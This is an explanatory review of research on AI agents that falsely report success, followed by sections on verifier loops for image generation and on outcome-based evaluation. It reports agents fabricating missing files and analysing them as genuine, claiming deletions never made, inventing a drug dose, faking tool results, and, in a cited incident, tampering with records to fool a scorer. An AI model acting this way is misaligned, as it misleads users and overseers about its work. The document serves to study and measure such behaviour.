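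The 80.4% figure does not describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases, but it could have been consistently wrong. Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test, so the true rates could be higher.

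### Reports on impossible tasks

OverclaimBench tests whether agents admit to skipping work they could have done, while *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they admit that a task was impossible. The title refers to employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Its 200 tasks are of five types, set in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and each contains an ordinary obstacle. The instructions never ask the agent to lie. GPT-5 judged the final replies of 11 models, including its own.

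| Obstacle | Behaviour measured | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading a file do not work | Answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Answers without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similarly named one can be read | Uses the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
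| There is no download tool | Does not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30.0–97.5% |
| The document to download does not exist | Does not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the two download tasks, some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were genuine. This happened in 22.3% of runs where the agent had no download tool and 45.0% of runs where the document did not exist. An agent that labelled its document as synthetic counted as honest. GPT-5 often wrote such files but labelled them, which kept its fabrication rates at 5% and zero.

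All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on simulated everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox. Each task included pressure of some kind, such as a notice from an authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. The share of runs with a misleading report ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 1.7%. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

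Claude Opus 5 gave no misleading reports in 472 judged runs of AgentDecept, but gave them in 59% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The two benchmarks use different judges and definitions, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that many obstacles in AgentDecept produced an error or a message, while an agent that leaves a file unopened sees no message. This would fit the finding by Sethi and colleagues that agents report failures much more honestly when the failures are explicitly marked.

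### What the record can show about intent

Guo and colleagues define upward deception as a final report that suggests success when the record shows failure. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, but their logs show that some agents had detected the problem. Ignorance doesn't easily explain one case, in which the agent's own program printed "Dose found: None" for a drug and the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

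A reader still can't tell from the log why the agent gave a dose. It might have been trying to mislead the user, or it might have been completing the answer in the requested form without representing the user's beliefs at all, and the final reply could be identical in both cases. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) reused the impossible tasks but replaced the word "deception" with "unfaithfulness" because they thought an agent's record alone could not establish intent.

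A stronger design would first establish what the agent can recognise and then change its incentives. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this with a company's customer-service agents. It uses a neutral question to confirm that the agent can identify what the customer is owed, then introduces an incentive to deny it. If the agent changes its answer, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Guo and colleagues did not separately record what each agent could identify before the task began.

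### What developers report

Nolan quotes OpenAI as admitting in 2025 that its coding agent, Codex, would sometimes falsely claim to have completed "extremely difficult or impossible software engineering tasks". In one example, Codex had been asked to modify code that did not exist.

By 2026, developers' safety reports had categories for false claims of success. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

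These categories and OverclaimBench's 80.4% measure different things. Anthropic's measure comes from an automated audit, OpenAI's category applies to coding traffic, and OverclaimBench's percentage covers only reviews with unopened files. One model could have very different rates on all three. For ordinary use, Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found. This figure is not the share of sessions that contained a false report.

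### Phrases and expectations learned from text

The simplest explanation is that a success claim is the most likely continuation of the text. It has three premises:

1. In a model's training text, a request for a piece of work usually comes before a reply that delivers it.
2. The model has learned this pattern and tends to continue it.
3. Evidence of failure in the context is sometimes too weak to override the pattern.

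Gemini's account of the hidden dove fits this well, since it is what one would expect to read about a magic eye picture. A finding from OverclaimBench is stronger evidence. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual approval. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It described the proof that mathematicians normally write instead of the one in the file, much as ChatGPT described the word in the request instead of the letters in its drawing.

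In AgentDecept, after its tool calls ended in errors, GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote what looked like tool results, including ID numbers for returned purchases. A model could plausibly produce such text by continuing a familiar pattern.

This explanation accounts less well for the large differences between models. All of them learned from huge amounts of text, yet Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had very different rates on the same AgentDecept tasks. Later training must have changed the pattern in at least some of them. The explanation also doesn't predict when an agent will take several steps to create a false document, although each step could continue a pattern of its own.

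### Prompts that offer no way to report failure

A prompt may specify what a successful reply looks like but include no way to report failure. For example, an agent that must answer with one of four options can't report that a file would not open without breaking the required format. This explanation assumes that the agent would report the failure if the format allowed it.

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of the required answer format by removing it from the tasks with unreadable or irrelevant files. The rate of unreported failure fell in all three models tested, from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95.0% to 72.5%, and from 87.5% to 52.5%. In a test described in conference slides, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a tool for reporting failure. The rate fell from 92.5% to 25.0% when the reading tools were broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when there was no download tool. The slides give one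 set of results and don't name the model, so it is unclear how widely the results apply.

Sethi and colleagues likewise sharply reduced dishonest replies with one short instruction that named a failure state. Prompts clearly matter, but OverclaimBench shows that they can't be the whole explanation. Its instructions asked every agent to report how it had scoped the review, an obvious place to mention unopened files, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

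Many false reports also remain when models are asked directly to be honest. Xu and colleagues tested two small models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-8B, on the impossible tasks with three different prompts.

| Prompt | Gemma3-12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Urges the agent not to give up | 57.9% | 80.9% |
| Neutral | 57.9% | 73.6% |
| Asks the agent to report limitations | 37.7% | 33.1% |

The figures are the shares of reports that falsely indicated success. Pressure made little or no difference compared with the neutral prompt, so these models hid failures even without it. The honest prompt reduced false reports from both models, but about a third of their reports were still false.

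### Training that rewards looking successful

After learning from text, most assistants are trained further. People or programs grade their output, and the training makes highly graded output more likely. If the grader sees only the final reply, a convincing false claim can get as high a grade as a true one.

Suppose a false success claim earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader discovers the truth. An honest report of failure earns a. If the grader discovers a share q of the false claims, a false claim earns 1 − q on average, and training favours it whenever

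1 − q > a

If honestly reporting a failure earns a reward of 0.3, the grader has to catch more than 70% of false success claims before honesty has the higher expected reward.

Leon Lang and colleagues (2024) studied training on human feedback under partial observation, where the evaluator sees only part of what the system did. Smyth and colleagues cite Lang's result that such training can inflate the evaluator's impression of success. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argued in April 2026 that current agents oversell incomplete work because they optimise for "apparent success". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. This would be expected if harder tasks take more effort to complete but are still easy to report as complete.

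According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false statements that its model o3 made about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. OpenAI has access to its own training process, so its explanation is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but it concerns only one model.

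In an example from AgentDecept, a user asked an agent to forward an email with a label for returning a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file name, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. Zhang and colleagues point out that the second agent received the higher score for completing the task. Training on that score would reinforce the false report.

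Graders' preferences may explain why agents skip work as well as why they hide it. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders favoured long answers because they looked thorough. Long answers are expensive, so developers then rewarded brevity. Singhal thinks too much of this pressure leads models to do less than the user asked. It could also encourage them to leave what they skipped out of their reports.

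### An experiment on rewarding claims that nobody can check

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tests whether rewards cause false claims, which correlations can't establish, by training small models under different rewards. In one version, a model judges whether a computer program is correct. If it answers "correct", it gets a reward b without any check. If it answers "buggy", it must also supply an input on which the program fails, and it gets a reward r if a checker confirms the failure.

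When the program has a bug, the answer "correct" is a bluff that always pays. An honest attempt pays only if the model finds a suitable input, which happens with probability p. The simplest prediction is that training will preserve honesty if

p × r > b

Before training, one of the models could find a valid input for 73.5% of the buggy programs it tried. At that rate, honesty had the higher expected reward only if the reward for a confirmed bug was at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

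Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. No model trained above the threshold ended up almost always choosing the unchecked answer. Honest answers nearly disappeared in most conditions when models were trained well below the threshold. Some models trained just below it recovered, because their honest attempts improved with practice until they earned more than bluffing did.

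One comparison paired models that received the reward for honesty after a successful check with models that received it at random, with the same average reward at the start. In the nine pairs below the threshold, five of the models with a real checker stayed honest or recovered, and two had unclear outcomes. All nine models rewarded at random ended up bluffing. This suggests that checking the work matters even when it doesn't change the initial average reward.

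Rewarding bug reports too heavily caused the opposite error. When the reward was three times the threshold, two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. A developer who rewards honest reports of failure too heavily could therefore get a model that reports failure when it has succeeded.

The experiment shows that a reward can produce bluffing, but not that commercial models learned to make false success claims this way. The models in the experiment had fewer than about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their tasks were narrow. They judged programs and puzzles rather than reporting on their own work.

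### A wrongly learned goal

A model could learn to make false claims even if no grader ever rewarded one. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then have rewarded doing the work and reporting it equally. A model that had learned only to report success would look the same as one that had learned to do the work, until a task was long or tedious enough that it reported success without finishing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

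The explanation holds only if such cases were absent or very rare in training. It fits the fact that smaller sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. It is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of o3, in which graders saw attempts that only looked successful and rewarded them. The two explanations could still apply to different models.

If the goal was wrong because certain cases were missing, adding those cases should help. OpenAI did add impossible tasks to its training, and Guo and colleagues think that OpenAI's measures against deception explain why GPT-5 always reported that a nonexistent document could not be downloaded. But when the tool was missing, GPT-5 failed to report 72.5% of failed downloads. The later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The training may have taught these models to admit some kinds of failure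 but not to report accurately in general. Measuring how much it helped would require comparing them with versions of the same models that lacked this training.

### Deliberate concealment

An agent would need three things to conceal a failure deliberately: information that it had failed, some representation of what the user would believe, and a tendency to choose the report because it would create a false belief. The logs from the impossible tasks often contain evidence that the agent had information about its failure, but the evidence for the other two conditions is much weaker.

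Some researchers look for evidence inside the model with a probe, a simple program that tries to predict something from the model's internal numerical states. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to a model before training, to distinguish puzzles with a "derivable" answer from those without one, then applied it to ten models that had learned to bluff. These models gave the same answer to nearly all the puzzles, but the probe still ranked the two kinds correctly in 92–99% of pairs, so the information was still present even though it no longer determined the answer.

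Training offers a simpler explanation for this behavior than lying does, though one would expect a liar to behave the same way. One answer earned a higher reward, and nothing in the reward required the model to consider what anyone would believe.

Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict false completion reports by three agents. The probes' AUROC scores were between 0.91 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance, and the predicted risk was often high before the agent wrote its final report. But every false report in their data came from a task with an obstacle, while many honest reports came from tasks with working tools. So a probe could get part of its score by detecting that a tool had failed, without detecting anything about the agent's plans.

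Zhang and colleagues obtained a score of 0.979 for explicit false claims by passing the records of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applying the probe to that model's states. Whatever the probe detected was available to any capable reader of the records, so it can't be evidence of a private intention in Gemini.

The best evidence that agents sometimes act on what an evaluator will see comes from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation, which found that agents expecting a scorer to inspect their records had tested ways of tampering with those records. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Faking a record for an inspector is closer to concealment than claiming success too early is. But these agents were trying to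 beat an evaluation, so their behavior is weak evidence that an agent that fails to mention an unopened file has the same purpose.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing studies mostly change the prompt given to a finished model, so they can't separate explanations that depend on training. A better experiment would begin with a model that has learned from text but has not yet received any graded training. Researchers would keep one copy unchanged and train three others on similar work:

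- for one copy, the grader would see only the final reply;
- for another, the grader would see the full record of tool calls and results;
- the last would train only on tasks easy enough that it always did the work it reported.

They would then give all four copies the same long tasks, some with obstacles and some without. Half of the prompts would include a field for reporting failure. Half would also state that the user will receive the full record.

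| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Phrases learned from text | The unchanged copy already makes many false claims |
| No way to report failure | False claims become rare in every copy when the prompt has a field for failure |
| Rewards for looking successful | The copy whose grader saw only replies makes far more false claims than the copy whose grader saw the record |
| A wrongly learned goal | The copy trained on easy tasks is accurate on similar tasks but makes false claims on long ones |
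| Deliberate concealment | False claims become less common when the agent expects the user to receive the record |

More than one of these results could occur, since the explanations are compatible. The last result would be ambiguous, because a notice that mentions the record might just remind the agent to consult it. Researchers could compare that notice with one saying the record will be deleted before the user sees anything. Since both mention the record, a reminder would be less likely to explain any difference between their effects. The tasks without obstacles are needed to detect a copy that has only learned to report failure every time.

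## Checking the finished image with another model

A coordinating model that hasn't examined a picture can pass it to a verifier, a model or program that inspects a result and accepts or rejects it. The verifier's answer depends on the picture, so it can supply the evidence that an unverified caption lacks. But a verifier can mistakenly accept a picture that is wrong.

### Turning a request into questions

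Most checks begin by splitting the request into small questions. Suppose a user asks for a rabbit with four ears to the left of a red sign that reads "OPEN". A language model could turn this into six questions:

1. Is there a rabbit? (object)
2. Does the rabbit have four ears? (count)
3. Is there a sign? (object)
4. Is the sign red? (attribute)
5. Is the rabbit to the left of the sign? (relation)
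6. Does the sign read "OPEN"? (text)

A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, then answers each question from the picture. The answers show which requirement failed, so the pipeline can also use them to repair the picture.

Yushi Hu and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 as TIFA. GenEval, from the same year, instead uses an object detector, a program that finds objects in a picture and marks their positions. VQAScore, from 2024, asks a vision-language model only whether the image shows the whole prompt, and uses the probability of a "yes" as the score. GenEval 2, from 2025, has 800 prompts and, like TIFA, uses separate questions for each one.

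GenEval had become too easy for the best systems. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 74.0 on GenEval and only 29.0 on GenEval 2 for the generator Qwen-Image-2512. Its own system, GenRevisit, scores 98.4 on GenEval.

The score also depends on how the answers are combined. GenEval 2 takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the vision-language model assigns to the correct answers, so a single low value lowers the score sharply. If the probability is 0.05 for the ears and 0.95 for each of the other five questions, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the geometric mean is 0.58. A rule that requires every answer to be right gives the picture a score of zero.

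A strict rule is closest to what a success claim means, but it also increases the effect of the verifier's errors. If a verifier answers each of the six questions correctly 97% of the time, independently, it will reject 17% of correct pictures. Suppose instead that it is equally accurate on five of the questions but misses a wrong number of ears 30% of the time. Its average accuracy over the six questions is still above 92%, but it will accept 26% of pictures whose only fault is the number of ears, so its accuracy on the details that the generator gets wrong matters more than its average accuracy.

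### How far automatic checks agree with people

Object detectors, vision-language models and human raters have different weaknesses. A detector's boxes make counts and positions easy to calculate, but it can find only the kinds of object it has learned, which may not include ears. A vision-language model can answer almost any question, but it may rely on what is usual or on the question's wording rather than on the image. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested without images did this. People can judge unusual requests, but they are slow, cost money and sometimes disagree.

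Gonuguntla's detection program agreed with human raters 81% of the time, which is good enough to compare two generators over hundreds of pictures. But for a user checking a single picture, the program's answer would differ from the raters' about one time in five.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also compare automatic scores with human ratings in *COMFYCLAW*. They built ComfyClaw, a system that checks and repairs pictures, and compared it with a single unchecked attempt. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored the pictures out of 100. Two people also rated samples of the pictures on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each one. The table shows the changes in both scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlling the system, for two image generators and four sets of prompts.

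| Prompts | LongCat-Image, automatic | LongCat-Image, human | Z-Image-Turbo, automatic | Z-Image-Turbo, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 2 | +23.5 | +0.39 | +20.1 | +0.78 |
| DPG-Bench | +1.6 | +0.93 | +2.1 | +0.06 |
| OneIG, English | +9.0 | +1.05 | +9.4 | +0.17 |
| OneIG, Chinese | +3.6 | +1.02 | +7.8 | +0.07 |

The automatic and human scores rose together in all eight cases, but the sizes of the gains did not match well. With LongCat-Image, the largest automatic gain came with the smallest human gain. The mismatch is partly because the human scale combined agreement with the prompt, beauty and technical quality, while the automatic score measured only agreement with the prompt. The DPG-Bench scores also started near 89, which left little room for improvement. The study paid for 2,400 ratings of 2,400 images, so apparently only one person rated each image, which leaves no way to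 measure how often the two raters would have agreed.

Scores from different automatic tests may not be comparable. In results that Wang and colleagues collected from several sources, Qwen-Image scores 71.1 on GenEval 2's questions about actions, while its later version, Qwen-Image-2512, scores 22.1. The drop seems more likely to come from a change in the vision-language model that answered the questions, or in its settings, than from such a large loss of ability.

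### A checking loop step by step

A pipeline can use a verifier to decide whether to deliver an image or try again. *ImageRSI* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop.

1. Parse the request. A language model turns it into a list of requirements, covering objects, attributes, counts, positions and exact text. The list stays the same throughout, so a later prompt cannot succeed by dropping a difficult requirement.
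2. Generate a picture. A language model writes the prompt, using the list, any facts it has looked up and advice from a library of past results. The image generator draws one picture.
3. Inspect the picture. The verifier receives the request, the list and the picture. It gives a score from 1 to 5 for each of five qualities: following the instructions, factual accuracy, visible defects, appearance and physical plausibility.
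4. Accept or retry. Fixed rules accept the picture if its weighted average is at least 4.5. A score of 3 or less for instructions or defects normally rules it out whatever the average. After a rejection, a language model rewrites the prompt to correct the faults that the verifier found.
5. Stop. The loop ends at the first accepted picture or after two repairs. If it has accepted none of the three pictures, it returns the one with the highest score, which Han and colleagues call a fallback and do not count as accepted.

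In one example, the image had to show a desert petrol station with the complete Shell emblem on both the canopy and the pump. The first picture had the scallop shell in both places but not the word "Shell". The verifier detected the omission, and the next prompt specified the name and listed "graphic only, no text" among the things to avoid. The second picture met all nine requirements on the checklist for that request, while the first had met six.

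An average can hide a fault even when the verifier notices it. In ImageRSI, the instructions have a weight of 0.40 out of a total of 1.20. A picture that scores 4 for instructions and 5 for everything else has an average of

(0.40 × 4 + 0.80 × 5) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 4.67

and the loop accepts it. An optional version of ImageRSI avoids this by marking each requirement as pass, fail or unknown, and accepts a picture early only if every requirement passes. If a hat hid part of the rabbit's head, for example, the number of ears would remain unknown.

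ComfyClaw uses a checklist but also combines it with an overall score. Its agent builds pictures in ComfyUI, a program in which users connect the steps of image generation into a diagram, and the agent can change these steps as well as the prompt. The same language model then acts as the verifier. It marks each requirement as pass or fail and scores the picture's detail and general match with the prompt out of 10. The combined score is

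r = 0.6 × (requirements passed ÷ all requirements) + 0.4 × (detail score ÷ 10)

ComfyClaw stops when r exceeds a threshold or after a fixed number of attempts, then delivers the picture with the highest r. It can choose a picture that misses a requirement over one that meets them all. For example, a picture that meets four of five requirements and has a detail score of 10 gets an r of 0.88, while one that meets all five and has a detail score of 6 gets 0.84.

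*RS-Gen* (Bian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also rewrites and redraws after a rejection. As described, the loop ends only when the verifier finds that the picture fully matches the user's intent. The paper mentions no fallback there, so the loop has no way to deliver a picture the verifier has rejected.

A repair can also damage something that was already correct. In another of Han and colleagues' examples, a request called for two assistants in a radiation laboratory. The language model could revise the prompt freely but was not told what was wrong. The new picture had three assistants and met six of ten requirements, down from eight. To address this problem, GenRevisit lets its agent return to any earlier picture and edit it. Wang and colleagues took 200 unfinished attempts and had the agent make two more pictures for each. The average GenEval 2 score was 50.2 when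 the agent had to edit the latest picture, 52.4 when it had to edit the best one so far, and 55.2 when it could choose which picture to edit.

The reported double-check in the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images could be a loop like these.

### What the loops gained

All three systems improved on their baselines, but only part of the improvement came from checking, because the systems also look up facts, rewrite prompts or learn from earlier pictures. The table separates the contribution of checking and repair from that of these other steps, as far as the studies allow.

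| System and test | Baseline | Full system | Gain from checking and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRSI, ImageReq-Bench | 38.3% | 65.7% | 12.3 points |
| ComfyClaw, average of four tests | 60.3 | 69.5 | 5 to 6 points |
| RS-Gen, WISE_Verified | 0.510 | 0.823 | 0.029 |
| RS-Gen, RISEBench | 19.4 | 39.1 | 3.9 points |

The baseline for ImageRSI and RS-Gen is the image generator or editor on its own. For ComfyClaw, the baseline is an agent with tools that makes one attempt without a verifier, with scores averaged over three agents and two generators. The tests use different scales, so the gains are comparable only within a row.

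ImageReq-Bench has 961 requests, each with a checklist of about 8.5 items, and counts a picture as correct only if it meets every item. On the 431 test requests, ImageRSI's first pictures were already correct 53.4% of the time, because of the better prompts. Han and colleagues compared several ways to use one more picture after a rejection and found that the verifier's diagnosis helped much more than the extra attempt. Redrawing from the same prompt and keeping the better picture raised the result to only 55.0%. Telling the language model that the picture had failed, without naming the fault, gave 56.6%. Naming the fault and keeping the list of requirements fixed gave 65.7%.

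In RS-Gen, checking contributed about 9% of the total gain on WISE_Verified, which tests general knowledge, and 20% on RISEBench, which tests image editing that requires reasoning. Most of the rest came from searching for information and reasoning before generating the image. This fits what the tests measure, since supplying a fact the generator lacks helps more than checking its image afterward.

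If the same model checked the pictures inside the loop and judged the final results, the loop could gain points by satisfying that model's mistakes. The systems differ in how well they avoid this:

- ImageRSI's final evaluator was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different model from the verifier, and its verdict on a test request never reached the loop. But Han and colleagues built the library of advice from Gemini's verdicts on 530 other requests. Without the library, the system got 55.7% of requests right instead of 65.7%, so some of those ten points could reflect Gemini's preferences.
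- ComfyClaw's final scores came from Qwen3-VL-8B. This was independent when Claude ran the system, but less so when another Qwen model did. The blind human ratings give separate support.
- RS-Gen's agent ran on Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, while Qwen3.5 and GPT-4.1 judged the results of the two tests. These are different models, though Bian and colleagues do not report human ratings alongside the main scores.

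GenRevisit raised the GenEval 2 score from 29.0 to 84.3, but it is a weaker case because it was trained to improve the same kind of score and used that kind of score to choose which picture to deliver. Its high result on the older GenEval, which relies on a detector, suggests that much of the improvement is real.

### What "checked" means

A verifier's acceptance means different things for easy and hard requests. Suppose it accepts 95% of right pictures and 30% of wrong ones. The second figure is its false acceptance rate. If the generator draws the right picture with probability p, the share of accepted pictures that are right is

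0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.30(1 − p))

The table applies this to 10,000 easy requests, which the generator gets right 70% of the time, and 10,000 hard ones, which it gets right 10% of the time. The pipeline tries up to five times and stops at the first accepted picture. The calculation assumes that each attempt and each check is independent of the others.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
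| Accepted pictures that are right | 88% | 26% |
| Accepted and right | 8,800 | 2,334 |
| Accepted but wrong | 1,191 | 6,634 |
| No accepted picture after five tries | 9 | 1,032 |
| Average number of pictures drawn | 1.3 | 2.5 |

About 90% of hard requests end with an accepted picture, but nearly three quarters of those pictures are wrong. The verifier has the same error rates as on the easy requests, but it receives so many more wrong pictures that it accepts more wrong ones than correct ones. In most accepted cases, a reply that said "I checked the picture, and the rabbit has four ears" would be wrong about the ears, even though the picture had been checked.

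The loop delivers 2,334 right pictures on hard requests, compared with 1,000 from a single unchecked attempt at each. But how often the loop ends in acceptance would mislead a developer who judged it by that measure. For 90% of the accepted pictures to be right on hard requests, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 30% to about 1.2%. With this stricter verifier, the loop would accept a picture for only 43% of requests, but it would deliver about 3,850 right pictures because it would stop less often at a wrong one.

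Real false acceptance rates can be close to the one in this example. When Han and colleagues compared their verifier's decisions with Gemini's judgments of delivered pictures, the false acceptance rate was 24.8%. It rose to 37.1% when they left out the score for following instructions. These figures depend on Gemini being right, and the loop had already selected the pictures, so the rate for new pictures may differ. If the 24.8% rate applied to ImageRSI's first pictures, 53.4% of which were right, at most 82% of the accepted pictures would be right, even if the verifier never rejected a correct one.

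### When the attempts run out

When the loop rejects every attempt but returns a picture anyway, the pipeline needs to report that picture differently from an accepted one. In the example of hard requests, fewer than 1% of rejected pictures are right. Even if the pipeline always picked a right picture from the five rejected ones when there was one, fewer than 4% of these fallbacks would be right, compared with 26% of accepted pictures.

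The verifier's rejections are evidence of failure. If the coordinating model receives only the fallback picture, it lacks this evidence and may present the picture as a success. If it also receives the verdicts, it can report the result honestly, for example by saying, "None of the three pictures passed the check. This one is the closest, but the rabbit seems to have two ears." Han and colleagues record accepted and fallback pictures separately, but this helps users only if the reply tells them which kind they received.

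A loop without a limit never reports this kind of failure. In the same example, it would eventually accept a picture for every hard request, and 74% of those pictures would be wrong. Requests that should have ended in a reported failure would become further false successes.

### Verifiers that share the generator's errors

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* that a loop in which a verifier gives feedback to a generator is no better than generation without feedback if the two share the same bias. If the request is for a rabbit with four ears, a generator trained almost entirely on two-eared rabbits may draw two, and a verifier with similar training may report four because the request mentions four.

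The objection is correct if a verifier shares all of the generator's errors, because it then catches none of them. But a verifier may share only some of them. Suppose a verifier cannot recognise the faults in 24% of wrong pictures, and accepts 95% of those but only 10% of the other wrong pictures. Its overall false acceptance rate is about 30%, the same as in the earlier example, so it is still useful on average.

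However, the check changes the mix of errors. About 75% of the wrong pictures this verifier accepts have faults it cannot recognise, so a second check by the same model would help little. If a request always produces such a fault, the objection holds completely, and the loop would accept the first picture.

The experiments also count against the strong form of the objection. ComfyClaw improved even though one language model both directed the work and checked it. But that model did not generate the images, so it could detect the generator's mistakes while missing any mistake in how it interpreted the request. On another test, MindBench, ImageRSI did far better than the generator alone, even when its verifier and generator were both Qwen models.

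The quality of the verifier made a large difference on that test. The generator alone got 22.4% of the requests right. With the same generator and loop, the result ranged from 24.2% with Qwen3.6-Plus as the verifier to 44.2% with GPT-6 Astra. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 38.6% before Han and colleagues trained it to judge pictures and 48.2% afterwards. The 24.2% result is surprising because the better prompts should have helped even with a useless verifier. Qwen3.6-Plus may have done harm by rejecting good pictures or choosing poor fallbacks.

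The risk is greater when a single model draws the pictures and judges them. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) examines such models when their own judgements serve as the training reward. The generator and the judge share parameters, so an update meant to improve the pictures can also change the standard for judging them. Scores could then rise because the judge had become more lenient. A separate verifier with fixed parameters avoids this problem, but a generator trained for long enough against any fixed verifier may still learn to exploit its errors.

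### Verifiers that see more than the picture

A verifier can also err when it receives too much information. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) studied agents that make videos and a vision-language model that checks the videos. Along with each video, the verifier could read a record of the agent's plan and tool calls. A plan that described the requested scene and a status that marked the call as successful were enough to make the verifier accept failed videos, even when nothing in the record claimed that anyone had checked them.

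The study then let agents choose between making a new video and actions that used fewer resources, such as adding a written account of the plan to the record. Agents that first tried whichever action used the fewest resources often got a failed video accepted, without needing to deceive anyone. In the paper's words, the mechanism was "each stage's claims becoming the next stage's evidence". The same problem occurs when a coordinating model repeats a subagent's claim, except that here a verifier has also approved the claim.

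When the verifier received only the video frames for visual requirements, the true pass rate rose to 0.86. The remaining errors came from the verifier misreading the frames. ImageRSI similarly keeps its verifier from seeing the prompt sent to the generator or the advice from the library. A separate step reads them only after the scores are final.

A verifier needs the user's request, but the request can suggest the answer. "Does the rabbit have four ears?" contains the answer the user hopes for, while "How many ears does the rabbit have?" does not. GenEval 2 includes counting questions of the second kind. A developer can measure the effect by giving the verifier pictures with known faults, such as two-eared rabbits paired with a request for four ears, and counting how many it accepts.

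## Evaluating the end result instead of the transcript

A verifier inside a pipeline helps decide whether the user receives a picture, while an evaluator outside it can measure how often the pipeline's success claims are true. The most direct way is an outcome check, which tests the final product or state without relying on the system's own report. For the four-eared rabbit, the evaluator would count the ears in the delivered picture without reading the caption.

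### The message, the record and the result

After a run, an evaluator can examine the agent's final message, the record of its steps (often called a transcript or trajectory) and the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, illustrates the difference between the transcript and the result with a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the result is whether the database contains a reservation.

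| | In the rabbit example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| **Final message** | The caption | What the system claimed |
| **Record** | The rewritten prompt, the image call, and whatever returned to the coordinating model | What the components did and what evidence the coordinating model had |
| **Result** | The delivered picture | Whether the rabbit has four ears |

Comparing the message with the result reveals a false success, but it can't detect an unverified success claim that happens to be true. An evaluator can find unverified claims and overclaims by comparing the message with the record.

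A transcript can mislead readers about the end result. Suppose a browser agent logs in to a website and then clicks "Log out" by mistake. The transcript contains a successful login, but the user is logged out at the end.

### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compares messages with results in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. One language model plays the customer and another plays the agent, which can look up and change company records. At the end of each run, a program compares the database with the state a correct solution would have produced. The runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 of the runs failed.

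Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. In a sample of 200 that excluded the ambiguous messages, human labels agreed with the phrase search 91.5% of the time.

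| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failed runs | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False successes, as a share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Honest failures | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Ambiguous | 17% | 24% | 18% |

The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it replies. In its false successes, it tended to use this reasoning to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

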